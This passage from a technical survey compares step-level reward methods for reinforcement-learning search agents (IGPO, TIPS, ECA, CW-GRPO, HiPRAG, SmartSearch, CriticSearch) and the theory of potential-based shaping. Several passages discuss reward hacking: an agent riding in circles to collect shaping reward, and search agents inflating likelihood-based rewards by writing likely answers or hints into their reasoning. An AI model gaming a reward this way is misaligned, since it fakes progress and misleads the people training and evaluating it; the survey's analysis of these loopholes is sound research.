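Scoring ten steps would normally take ten passes through the model, one on the rollout up to the end of each step. IGPO does it in a single pass by appending one copy of the reference answer per step to the end of the complete rollout and changing the attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens each token can draw on. The copy for step 2 can draw on the text up to the end of step 2 and on its own earlier tokens, but not on later steps or the other copies. GRPO already runs each rollout through the model to recompute its token probabilities, so the only extra work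 is processing the appended tokens. Wang and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.02 seconds per update, less than 0.02% of training time.

IGPO then normalizes the information gains and the final F1 scores separately within each group, using GRPO's formula for final rewards. It gives each token in a step the sum of the normalized rewards from that step to the end of the rollout, so a search also gets credit for what it makes possible later.

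### What IGPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models using Google as the search engine, with up to ten rounds per question and 16 rollouts per group. The table gives the average F1 over the seven question sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reward in training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
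| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

With a 7B model, IGPO beats GRPO by an average of 11.0 points on the four multi-hop datasets and 4.6 points on the three single-hop datasets. Multi-hop questions need more searches, so they should gain more if the step rewards improve credit assignment.

With information gain as the only reward, the agent does slightly better than with GRPO, even though nothing scores its own answer and, by the formula, the tokens of the answer step get no reward. At both model sizes, it does worse on every single-hop set and better on every multi-hop set, which suggests that finding the evidence was the harder part of the multi-hop questions. A stable run shows only that the agent didn't find a destructive exploit in that run, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the lack of collapse that the reward isn't subject to reward hacking.

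The 16.6-point gain at 3B may be partly due to a weak baseline. Plain GRPO with the same 3B model averaged 32.3 F1 here, compared with 45.9 on the same seven sets in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment*. That gap is large, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the search engine and training questions were different.

The finer design choices matter less. Using changes in probability instead of log-probability lowered the 7B average from 60.2 to 59.4, and normalizing both kinds of reward together lowered it further to 58.7. As in PiCA, the logarithm gives more weight to early progress on a hard question.

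Wang and colleagues also tested whether IGPO agents reach correct answers through sound reasoning. They took the questions that both the IGPO agent and the GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out the answer from the reasoning alone. With the 7B models, it succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO traces and 89.0% of the GRPO traces, and with the 3B models, on 94.6% and 91.2%. The widest gap at 7B was on MuSiQue, with 83.0% for IGPO and 76.1% for GRPO.

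So the IGPO traces contain more of what a reader needs to reach the answer. It is less clear whether their reasoning is also more faithful. The reward rises whenever the agent's text makes the reference answer more likely, so an agent can earn it by naming the likely answer early in its thoughts. Such a trace would do well in this test even if its reasoning were poor.

### When the question has several right answers

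IGPO scored below GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions. When Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, they found many ambiguous questions. For example, the reference answer to the HotpotQA question "Who is the author of Childhood?" is Leo Tolstoy. The agent searched, found Nathalie Sarraute's autobiography *Childhood*, and answered "Sarraute". That answer is correct for the question as written, but its F1 was 0. The search got an information gain of −0.81, which means the typical token of "Leo Tolstoy" became less than half as likely.

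A final-answer reward also marks Sarraute wrong. But if all the rollouts in a group answer Sarraute, they get the same reward and GRPO makes no update, while IGPO still pushes the agent away from the searches that lowered Tolstoy's probability the most. Wang and colleagues describe this as a defect in the data, not in the algorithm. Still, a method that learns more from each reference answer is also more sensitive to errors in those answers.

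### Why potential-based shaping preserves the best policy

Extra rewards for progress can teach an agent to collect those rewards instead of reaching the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, earning the reward again on every lap.

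Potential-based shaping, the idea behind PiCA's step reward, avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and added the following reward to each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The extra reward then leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential, even a misleading one. Other kinds of extra reward can change the best policy, and one can't rule this out without knowing more about the task.

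The reason is that the terms cancel. Take $\gamma = 1$, as IGPO does, and a rollout that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ with a total original reward of $U$. The new total is

$$U + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_{N-1})] = U + \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so a cyclist who returns to the same spot gains nothing. $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all rollouts of a question, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

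That leaves $\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on where the rollout ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. Reaching the first earns a reward of 0 and reaching the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. If the agent starts from a potential of 0 and $\gamma = 1$, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the end state that earns no reward.

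The remedy is to set the potential of the last state to zero. Each rollout of a question then has the total $U - \Phi(s_0)$, so the rollouts rank the same as they would without shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a learned potential won't necessarily be zero at the end, so the designer has to enforce this.

In the IGPO example, the potentials would become −3.0, −1.8, −1.9 and 0, and the rewards +1.2, −0.1 and +1.9. A rollout whose searches changed nothing would have potentials of −3.0, −3.0, −3.0 and 0, and rewards of 0, 0 and +3.0. The rewards add up to 3.0 in both cases. The answer step receives the last reward whether or not the answer is right, and that reward is larger when the searches achieved less. This counterintuitive reward keeps the ranking unchanged.

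### Whether the guarantee covers IGPO

IGPO's step reward is a difference of potentials, like the formula of Ng and colleagues, but it stops at the last search and never sets the final potential to zero. The gains in a rollout therefore add up to the likelihood after the last search minus the likelihood at the start, which can change how rollouts rank. Suppose one rollout goes from −3.0 to −0.5 and then answers wrongly, while another goes from −3.0 to −1.9 and answers correctly. Adding the answer reward gives totals of 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 and 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 before normalization, so the rollout with the wrong answer gets the higher total.

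Normalization also breaks the cancellation, because IGPO subtracts the group's mean gain from every step. When the mean is positive, a rollout with more steps loses more in total. Suppose one rollout has gains of +1.2 and −0.1, and another reaches the same likelihood with a single gain of +1.1. The mean of the three gains is 0.73, so after subtraction the first rollout totals −0.37 and the second +0.37, a difference due entirely to the extra step. When the mean is negative, subtracting it favours longer rollouts. IGPO also divides all the gains in a group by the same standard deviation, but this only changes their weight relative to the final reward.

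The changing scorer is less of a problem. IGPO's potential comes from the policy, which changes with every update. But the program scores all the steps of a rollout with the same version of the policy, so the middle terms still cancel. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the guarantee also holds for potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential as the agent learns. According to Grześ, the final potential still has to be zero when the potential changes during training.

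So the theorem doesn't cover IGPO. Wang and colleagues give a different theoretical argument that a higher total information gain puts a tighter limit on the errors that accumulate over a rollout, and that this lowers the minimum possible error rate. They assume that steps which lose less information earn more reward. Even if that is true, the actual error rate doesn't have to fall when the minimum does.

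However, it can be worth keeping the final potential, because if it is zero and only the goal earns a reward, every attempt that misses the goal gets the same return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point and keeps the final potential, giving up the guarantee in order to learn faster.

The problem is worse for GRPO because it compares rollouts of the same question. In a group where every answer is wrong, a zero final potential would give the first step of every rollout the same return (3.0 in the example above), whether the first search was good or bad. From the second step on, the return would be higher for rollouts whose earlier searches had achieved less. IGPO can learn about first searches from tied groups because its final potential isn't fixed at zero, which is also why the theorem doesn't cover it.

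### TIPS and the teacher's likelihood

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, presented at the ICLR conference, kept the guarantee and used PPO. Their potential comes from a teacher, a frozen copy of the policy that they replace with a newer copy every 200 updates or so. It is the logarithm of the total probability that the teacher gives to all accepted answers, so "Britney Spears" and "Britney Jean Spears" would both count. The step reward is

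$$\Delta_k = \alpha\,[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})]$$

where $S_k$ is the text up to the end of step $k$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward. The proof assumes no discounting, rewards only at the boundaries between steps, and a final potential of zero.

The table gives average exact match on the seven question sets.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 30.2 | 37.3 |
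| TIPS | 33.6 | 41.7 |

With the 7B model, the gain of TIPS over PPO comes almost entirely from three multi-hop datasets. Exact match rose from 34.5 to 43.0 on HotpotQA, from 32.9 to 43.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 8.9 to 17.1 on MuSiQue, but by less than 1.5 points on each of the other four datasets. Across five models from two families, the relative gain over PPO ranged from 7.3% to 34.0%. The comparison with GRPO is not very informative, because GRPO collapsed after about 320 updates. TIPS also added more overhead than IGPO, about 12% to the computation and 16 to 18% to the time per update.

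It isn't obvious why TIPS helps. Because the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $-\alpha\Phi(S_{k-1})$, which depends only on the state before the step. If two searches start from the same state and one finds the decisive passage while the other finds nothing, the shaping rewards from that step onwards still add up to the same amount. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ in PPO, so the advantage of a search uses this full sum and not just the immediate reward. The shaping therefore gives PPO no direct signal about which search was better.

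Shaping can change what the value model has to learn. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the true value of each state would leave a value of zero everywhere, which is easy to learn. The teacher's likelihood is a rough estimate of how well the rollout is going, so subtracting it may leave the value model with less to predict and make the advantages less noisy. This would fit *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011), which shows that for agents that learn a value for each action, shaping has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. The effect on the value model would also explain why TIPS depends on PPO, which Xie and colleagues list as a limitation.

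The choice of teacher had a large effect. The next table shows average exact match for two agents, each trained with three teachers. The PPO score for the Qwen3-4B agent is calculated from the relative gains reported in the paper.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B agent | Qwen3-4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37.3 | 45.1 |
| Frozen copy of the agent | 41.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after TIPS training | 30.0 | 45.9 |
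| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.0 | 43.0 |

The 7B agent did far worse with either of the other teachers than with no shaping. Xie and colleagues conclude that the teacher's similarity to the agent matters more than its strength. Under the theorem, the best policy is the same for any potential, but PPO may not reach it in 500 updates, and a bad potential can still ruin a training run.

Keeping the same teacher for the whole run gave lower scores than refreshing it, but still higher scores than PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the gains were largest when the average step reward was between 0.05 and 0.3. With step rewards between 0.3 and 1, the Qwen3-4B agent did worse than with PPO.

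Xie and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the highest likelihood so far, much as StepSearch keeps a record of its best matches. This variant averaged 35.2, below PPO. They suspect it loses useful information by ignoring steps that lower the likelihood.

### Scoring the documents without the agent's thoughts

IGPO and TIPS both score the whole rollout, including what the agent wrote. Suppose a search about Curious returns only perfume reviews, and the agent then writes that the singer might be Britney Spears, who comes from Mississippi. The probability of "McComb, Mississippi" then rises, even though no search has found anything useful. An agent could learn to earn rewards by writing hints in its reasoning.

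*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment* (ECA), from November 2026, removes this possibility. Wang and colleagues (not the IGPO team) give the scorer only the question and the documents retrieved so far, without duplicates and in a fixed order. The scorer is a frozen copy of the current policy, and the potential is again the length-averaged log-probability of the reference answer. Rewording a thought or a query changes the potential only if it brings in different documents.

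The drawback is that good reasoning earns no step reward either. If the agent has all the documents it needs and works out how they fit together, the potential stays the same.

ECA allows three searches. In one version, ECA-Horizon, the score of search $k$ is the potential after the last search minus the potential just before search $k$, divided by 6. In the paper's example, the potential starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after the second, and stays at −7 after the third. The first search scores (−7 + 8)/6 = 1/6, the second (−7 + 4)/6 = −1/2, and the third 0. Another version, ECA-Step, first limits each change to between −2 and +2. The changes of +4 and −3 become +2 and −2, which cancel, so the first search scores 0.

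Both versions of ECA then split the group of eight rollouts into two sets of four and normalize each rollout's score by comparing it with the other set. If scores were normalized across all eight and only one rollout found a good passage, its own score would raise the standard deviation, and it would get 2.47 whether the passage helped a little or a lot. Normalizing across all eight lowered the 3B average for ECA-Step by 2 points. A search that returns no new documents can't get a positive score. Finally, ECA multiplies the resulting score by 0.1 and adds it to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in that search step, but not to that of the final answer's tokens.

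Wang and colleagues trained all the methods in this table on the same 8,192 questions with the same number of rollouts. RLOO also uses only the final answer, and compares each rollout with the average of the others. The scores are average exact match.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| RLOO | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| ECA-Step | 38.1 | 41.7 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.2 | 42.6 |

The gain over GRPO is only 1 point at 3B, and the table gives one score per method and does not report the spread across runs. The gain is 4.8 points at 7B, but RLOO achieves more than half of that gain without step rewards.

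The searches changed more clearly. With the 3B model, GRPO training raised the share of rollouts that repeat a query from 24% to 42%, while ECA-Horizon kept it at 25%. On a MuSiQue question about where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located, the GRPO agent sent the same query three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The ECA-Horizon agent found Cabo Verde with its first search, then looked up the country's location and answered "central Atlantic Ocean".

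The rule against rewarding searches that return no new documents may explain much of this, since it directly targets repetition. At 7B, the repeated-query rate was 0.7% with GRPO and 8.4% with ECA-Horizon.

None of the experiments compares scoring only the documents with scoring the whole rollout under otherwise identical training. ECA-Horizon scores higher than the published results for TIPS at 3B (38.2 to 33.6), but so does the GRPO baseline in the same table, at 37.2, so most of the difference must come from the training setup. Leaving the agent's thoughts out of the scoring closes an obvious loophole, but nobody has shown how much it improves the agent.

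ECA does provide good evidence on tied groups. During the 3B training of ECA-Horizon, all eight rollouts failed in 3,285 of 8,192 groups (40%), and the step scores gave a learning signal in 97.8% of these. But having a signal doesn't guarantee better results. When Wang and colleagues applied the scores of ECA-Step only to the query tokens, not the reasoning before them, 98.0% of the failed groups still had a signal, yet average exact match fell to 35.3, below GRPO. They argue that the reasoning should receive credit because the agent decides what to search for there. However, *IG-Search* (2026) also applies an information-gain reward to query tokens and reports an improvement over methods that score whole rollouts, so this result may depend on other details of the method.

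Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can be essential without immediately making the answer more likely. The page that names Britney Spears doesn't mention McComb, so finding it may receive little reward by itself. ECA-Horizon partly solves this by also crediting the first search for the gains of later ones. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) treats likelihood scores as potentially unreliable. It has a separate model write an answer from the evidence after each step, and the reward is the change in that answer's score. This measures what a model can do with the evidence, but it requires generating an answer at every step.

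### A training collapse that information gain prevented

In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) applied the same idea to an agent that chooses documents from a fixed pool instead of writing queries. The scorer is the frozen starting model, which receives only the question and the documents the agent has read. Dou trained a 3B model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with a penalty of −2 for output in the wrong format.

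With GRPO, F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.430 after 50 updates. Then the agent began to break the format, and by update 150 every output did. Every rollout now received −2, so the rollouts in each group tied and the reward gave the agent no way to recover. With CIGPO, F1 reached 0.518 after 200 updates, and 12% of outputs broke the format.

The ties explain why the GRPO agent stayed stuck, but not why it started breaking the format while some groups were still mixed. Because of limited hardware, Dou used groups of only two rollouts, and ties are far more likely in groups that small than in groups of eight or sixteen. The improvement with CIGPO was uneven. Between updates 100 and 200, F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.518 while exact match fell from 0.242 to 0.150, so the answers overlapped more with the reference answers on average, but fewer matched exactly.

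## Using a language model to judge correctness and usefulness

A likelihood score can show that a search made the reference answer less likely, but not why. A judge model can tell whether the query was poor, the search engine returned the wrong page, or the agent misread a good one. It is a language model that reads a step and scores it against written criteria, usually as 1 or 0. It doesn't need gold passages, and some methods don't give it the reference answer either.

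### What the CW-GRPO judge checks

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) introduces CW-GRPO, which keeps the final-answer reward and uses a judge only to divide the credit among the searches. The judge is OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. For each step, it receives the question and the rollout up to the end of that step, but not the reference answer or any later steps.

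The judge is prompted to give each step two scores. Retrieval utility is 1 if the search returned relevant information that no earlier search had returned. Reasoning correctness is 1 if the agent's latest reasoning follows from the documents it already had and the query is for information the agent still needs. The judge must write an analysis before scoring and may not use outside knowledge. If the agent rewords a query that failed, the new attempt still counts as useful. If the agent confuses two entities with similar names, the step gets 0.

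A step counts as a contribution only if both scores are 1. Suppose the agent retrieves the passage naming Britney Spears, then writes that the singer is Beyoncé and searches for Beyoncé's birthplace. The first step still counts, but the second doesn't because its reasoning contradicts the passage.

### How the verdicts change the update

CW-GRPO starts with the usual GRPO advantage $A$ of the rollout, based on exact match. If the answer is correct, it divides this advantage among the $n$ searches:

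$$c_t = \frac{e^{\alpha p_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\alpha p_k}}, \qquad A_t = n\,c_t\,A$$

Here $p_t$ is the product of the two scores for step $t$, $c_t$ is the step's share of the credit, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares favour steps with $p_t = 1$. The factor $n$ keeps the average advantage of the searches at $A$. The tokens of the final answer have advantage $A$.

With $\alpha = 0$, every search gets $A$, as in plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to infinity, so the searches that pass both tests share all the credit equally.

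In the Curious group, the successful rollout had an advantage of 1.5 and three searches. Suppose the judge accepts the first two and rejects the third, on McComb's location, because the agent already had the answer. With $\alpha$ at infinity, the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Each of the first two searches then gets an advantage of 3 × 1/2 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the third gets 0, so CW-GRPO neither reinforces nor penalises it. With $\alpha = 1$, the advantages would be 1.90, 1.90 and 0.70. If the judge rejected all three searches, the shares would be equal and the update would be the same as in GRPO.

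### Why failed rollouts keep equal weights

If the answer is wrong, every search keeps the same negative advantage. Wang and colleagues argue that it is usually unclear which search caused a failure. A search may return nothing useful because the document collection lacks the fact, which isn't the agent's mistake. A search that looks redundant may be a sensible check, and a later search may go wrong only because the agent misread an earlier passage. An agent that answers too early makes its mistake in the answer step, not in a search. They consider confusion between similar entities the only pattern that can be detected reliably.

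The formula wouldn't work for failed rollouts anyway, because it would put all the blame on the searches that the judge approved. Failed rollouts would need the reverse weighting, with the blame on the rejected searches.

Weighting all steps in a failed rollout equally leaves much of the credit assignment problem unsolved. The good first search in the Kentwood rollout still gets −0.5, and groups in which every rollout fails still give no training signal. CW-GRPO stops rewarding bad steps in successful rollouts, but it still penalizes good steps in failed ones, which *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* found to be common. Wang and colleagues report no training run with other weights for failed rollouts, so we don't know whether equal weights are necessary.

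### Results of CW-GRPO

The test set contained 400 questions from the seven usual datasets that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had answered wrongly. The agents answered each question four times and were told not to rely on memory beyond common sense. The table gives average exact match for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| PPO, final answer only | 30.2 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 29.9 |
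| CW-GRPO with retrieval utility only | 28.6 |
| CW-GRPO with reasoning correctness only | 29.2 |
| CW-GRPO with both | 31.4 |

CW-GRPO's gain over GRPO is 1.5 points, or about six questions out of 400. Nearly half of it comes from Bamboogle, where exact match rose from 31.5 to 37.0, while HotpotQA didn't change. With Qwen3-1.7B, CW-GRPO scored 22.3 and GRPO 21.0, but MT-PPO, which gives explicit step rewards, scored 22.2.

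Wang and colleagues conclude from the ablation that both scores are necessary, since either one alone lets unhelpful steps receive credit. But both single-score versions did worse than GRPO, which gives credit to every step in a successful rollout. A step that fails one test also fails the combined test, so the single-score versions reject fewer steps than CW-GRPO, and their results should fall between those of GRPO and CW-GRPO. They fell below both, which suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as CW-GRPO's gain over GRPO.

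The results for $\alpha$ are also uneven, with exact match at 29.7 for $\alpha = 1$, 30.6 for $\alpha = 3$ and 30.5 for $\alpha = 5$. The judge's effect on the update was moderate even with $\alpha$ at infinity, because only about 14% of the searches in successful rollouts got no credit.

### HiPRAG and unnecessary searches

An agent can waste searches on facts it already knows, or rely on its memory when its memory is wrong. Penalising the number of searches reduces the first problem but can make the second worse. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks for both problems.

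In HiPRAG, from October 2025, the agent writes its reasoning as a series of tagged steps that each end in a conclusion. Some steps include a search, while others use only the model's own knowledge. To test whether a search was needed, the program gives the search query to the same model as a standalone question, without any search results. GPT-4.1 mini then compares this answer with the step's conclusion. If the two mean the same thing, the search was unnecessary. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the statements are true and whether the conclusion follows. If either check fails, the agent should have searched.

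One test question was where the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. An agent trained without these checks ignored the name in brackets, found three other artists with a song called "Slow Down" and looked up where each was born. HiPRAG's test counted the last of these searches, on Selena Gomez, as unnecessary because the model could already answer without searching. The HiPRAG agent took the performer's name from the question, ran one search and correctly answered Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania.

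The example also shows a gap in HiPRAG's test. All three birthplace searches were irrelevant to the question, but the test counts a search as needless only if the model could have answered the query from memory. It therefore misses irrelevant searches for things the model doesn't know.

### Correct answers first

HiPRAG turns the verdicts into a bonus for the whole rollout:

$$R = (1-\lambda_f)\,A + \lambda_f F + \lambda_p\, A F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

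In this formula, $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 for valid format and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of steps, and $N_{\text{good}}$ is the number that pass their check. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda_f = 0.2$ and $\lambda_p = 0.4$. The reward is 0.2 for a wrong answer in valid format, 0.8 for a correct answer in invalid format, and between 1 and 1.4 for a correct answer in valid format, depending on the share of good steps.

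Suppose the agent runs the three Curious searches and the model could have answered the last two from memory. Only one of the three steps is good, so the reward is 1 + 0.4/3 = 1.13. A rollout that searches only for the singer and correctly recalls the birthplace earns 1.4.

This order stops the agent from gaining more by searching efficiently than by answering correctly. But the bonus doesn't identify which steps earned it, and a good search in a failed rollout earns no bonus. The Kentwood and Houston rollouts both get 0.2. In GRPO, the bonus can break ties between correct rollouts but not between wrong ones.

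### What HiPRAG improved

Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match. Over the seven question sets, HiPRAG scored 4.8 to 11.2 points higher than the same training without the bonus in all six comparisons. The largest gain was for a 7B model trained with PPO, whose baseline of 53.3% was lower than the corresponding 3B model's.

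The next table separates the two checks for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with PPO. The needless rate is the share of searches that the agent didn't need, and the missing rate is the share of non-search steps that failed the fact check. All figures are percentages.

| Bonus | Accuracy | Needless | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| For necessary searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
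| For correct steps without a search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Almost all of the accuracy gain comes from checking the facts in steps without a search. Rewarding only necessary searches made the agent rely more on faulty memory and slightly lowered its accuracy. With both checks, the agent was a little more accurate than with the fact check alone, but when it didn't search, it made unsupported mistakes more than twice as often as with the fact check alone.

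HiPRAG's agent also searched less, averaging 1.75 searches per question compared with 2.45 for Search-R1 under the same PPO setup. In the matched comparison for the same 7B agent, the rate of needless searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. Wu and colleagues emphasise a larger fall, from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% figure comes from agents in earlier work.

The 3B agent's score depended heavily on the size of the bonus. It scored 59.6 with $\lambda_p = 0.2$, barely above the baseline, and 62.5 with $\lambda_p = 0.6$. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large bonus favours short, cautious rollouts and discourages extra steps that could correct a mistake.

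### SmartSearch and weak queries

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, January 2026) includes in its score whether a search found what the agent was looking for, which HiPRAG doesn't check. A rule first rejects a query as redundant if too many of the documents it retrieves have already appeared in the rollout. A judge then receives the question, the reference answer and the rollout up to that step. It approves the query if the agent needed the information and the results contain it.

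The results don't have to answer the original question, so the search that identifies Britney Spears as the singer gets full marks even if it barely raises the likelihood of "McComb, Mississippi".

The judge also explains its verdict, and SmartSearch uses the explanation to rewrite weak queries during training. In one example, the agent had to find which actor born on February 15, 1914 stars in *An Annapolis Story*. It found Kevin McCarthy in the cast and searched for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", but got a page about the American politician of that name and rejected the right answer. Using the judge's explanation of the mix-up, a model changed the query to "birthdate of Actor Kevin McCarthy", which returned the correct page, and the agent continued from there.

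The original and rewritten rollouts are the same up to the weak query, so a difference in their rewards is easier to trace to that query. The reward itself applies to the whole rollout. Leaving out a small format term, it is

$$r = \begin{cases}\max(1-\gamma\, n_{\text{bad}},\ \phi_{\min}) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ \min(\gamma\, n_{\text{good}},\ \phi_{\max}) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

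where $n_{\text{bad}}$ and $n_{\text{good}}$ count the rejected and approved queries, $\gamma$ is the weight of one query, and the two limits $\phi$ cap the effect. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the successful Curious rollout would get 0.9 if the judge rejected its third search. The Kentwood rollout would get 0.1 for finding Spears, and the Houston guess would get 0. Unlike HiPRAG, SmartSearch can therefore learn from groups in which every answer is wrong.

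Wen and colleagues trained a 3B agent in three stages. It first imitated only those rollouts from a 14B agent that had a correct answer and no weak queries. It then learned from pairs of better and worse rollouts, and finally trained with GRPO. Average exact match on the four multi-hop sets was 31.7 after the first stage, 33.5 after the second and 37.5 after the third.

StepSearch scored 30.1 in the same comparison. SmartSearch scored higher than that after imitation alone, so its final lead of 7.4 points doesn't isolate the effect of the step reward. The variants of the last stage show that effect more clearly. Standard GRPO scored 34.8, GRPO with the judge's scores in the reward 35.8, GRPO with rewritten queries 35.1, and GRPO with both 37.5.

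The judge was more valuable as a filter for training examples. When Wen and colleagues filtered the first-stage rollouts only for correct answers, the agent scored 28.7. Removing rollouts with weak queries raised the score to 31.7, even though it left only 60% of the data.

### A critic that reads the whole rollout

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge more information. The judge, called a critic, reads the complete rollout and the reference answer, then labels each search good (1) or bad (0). In one example, the agent must find which modern country contains the capital of a civilization that had several generals named Hanno. Its first search found Carthage, its second found that Carthage was in Tunisia, and its third was for "modern country of Tunisia". The critic labeled the first two searches good and the third bad.

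CriticSearch mixes these labels with the GRPO advantage $A$:

$$A_t = w\,\frac{r_t}{\sum_k r_k + \varepsilon} + (1-w)\,A$$

where $r_t$ is the label of search $t$, $w$ is the weight of the critic, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. For example, suppose the critic approves the first search of the Kentwood rollout and rejects the second. With $w = 0.5$, the first gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = +0.25 and the second gets −0.25. CriticSearch thus reinforces the search that found Spears even though the answer was wrong, which CW-GRPO can't do. If every rollout in the group failed, $A$ would be 0 and the good search would get +0.5.

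The formula makes the labels in each rollout sum to 1. As a side effect, a good search gets a smaller label when the agent's other searches were also good. The only good search in a rollout gets a label of 1, while three good searches get a third each.

The table shows average exact match on the four multi-hop sets, calculated from the scores on each.

| Critic | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
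| None | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, same size as the agent | 34.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.5 | 37.7 |

A critic the same size as the agent added about 3 points in both cases. In another comparison, Search-R1 collapsed after about 400 updates, while CriticSearch kept improving. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a larger critic trains a better agent. This held at 3B, but at 7B the average fell because exact match on Bamboogle dropped from 47.2 to 40.8, a difference of eight questions. Scores on the other three sets rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

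### Whether the judge should know the answer

*CriticSearch* and SWEET-RL both give a critic information that the agent lacks, though SWEET-RL does so outside search. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, compares the two.

Giving the judge the correct answer helps when the evidence is misleading. In the Kentwood rollout, the second search returns an accurate page about the right person, so a judge without the answer might approve the search and the reasoning that follows. The correct answer, "McComb, Mississippi", lets the judge detect that the agent has found the wrong town.

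However, such a judge, like IGPO, inherits errors in the reference answers. For the question about the author of *Childhood*, it would probably reject the search that found Nathalie Sarraute's book, while a judge without the answer could accept it. Judging in hindsight can also unfairly penalize a sensible search that returned nothing, because the agent couldn't have known this in advance.

Zhang and colleagues removed the reference answer from the critic's input to test its effect. The 7B agent's average fell from 38.4 to 36.6, which was still above the 35.3 without a critic. Most of the loss again came from Bamboogle, where exact match fell from 47.2 to 41.6. On HotpotQA, the agent did slightly better without the reference answer in the critic's input, scoring 44.9 compared with 44.2.

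They also compared the critics' labels with human labels on 20 rollouts. When the critics weren't given the answer, agreement fell from 0.75 to 0.71 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.70 to 0.62 for GPT-4o and from 0.54 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of model mattered more than access to the answer, since Qwen3-30B without the answer did about as well as GPT-4o with it. The critics read the whole rollout in both cases, so the test doesn't show how much seeing later steps helps.

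### How often judges agree with people

All four methods come with some comparison between the judge and human labels.

| Method | Judge | Extra information | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-GRPO | GPT-oss-120B | None | 96% of 97 steps |
| HiPRAG, needless searches | GPT-4.1 mini | None | 98.3%, 200 rollouts |
| HiPRAG, missing searches | GPT-5 mini | None | 95.6%, 200 rollouts |
| SmartSearch | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B | Reference answer | Over 80%, 100 rollouts |
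| CriticSearch, 7B agent | Qwen2.5-7B | Reference answer and later steps | 54%, 20 rollouts |

The judges that aren't given the answer have the highest agreement in the table, but most of them are stronger models doing different tasks, so the table isn't evidence against giving a judge the answer.

Some of the high figures are also weaker evidence than they look. In HiPRAG's tests, only about 2 to 8% of searches were needless, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right over 90% of the time. The 95.6% for missing searches is better evidence, because the fact check flags a large share of those steps.

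For CW-GRPO, the human annotator found that 58 of the 97 steps passed both tests, so a judge that approved every step would agree with the annotator 60% of the time. The judge's 96% agreement is far better, but it comes from successful rollouts of an agent trained with plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues published no figure for failed rollouts or for agents trained with the judge. They also refined the criteria during calibration, which may have fitted the criteria to these examples. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues report how often two people agree with each other.

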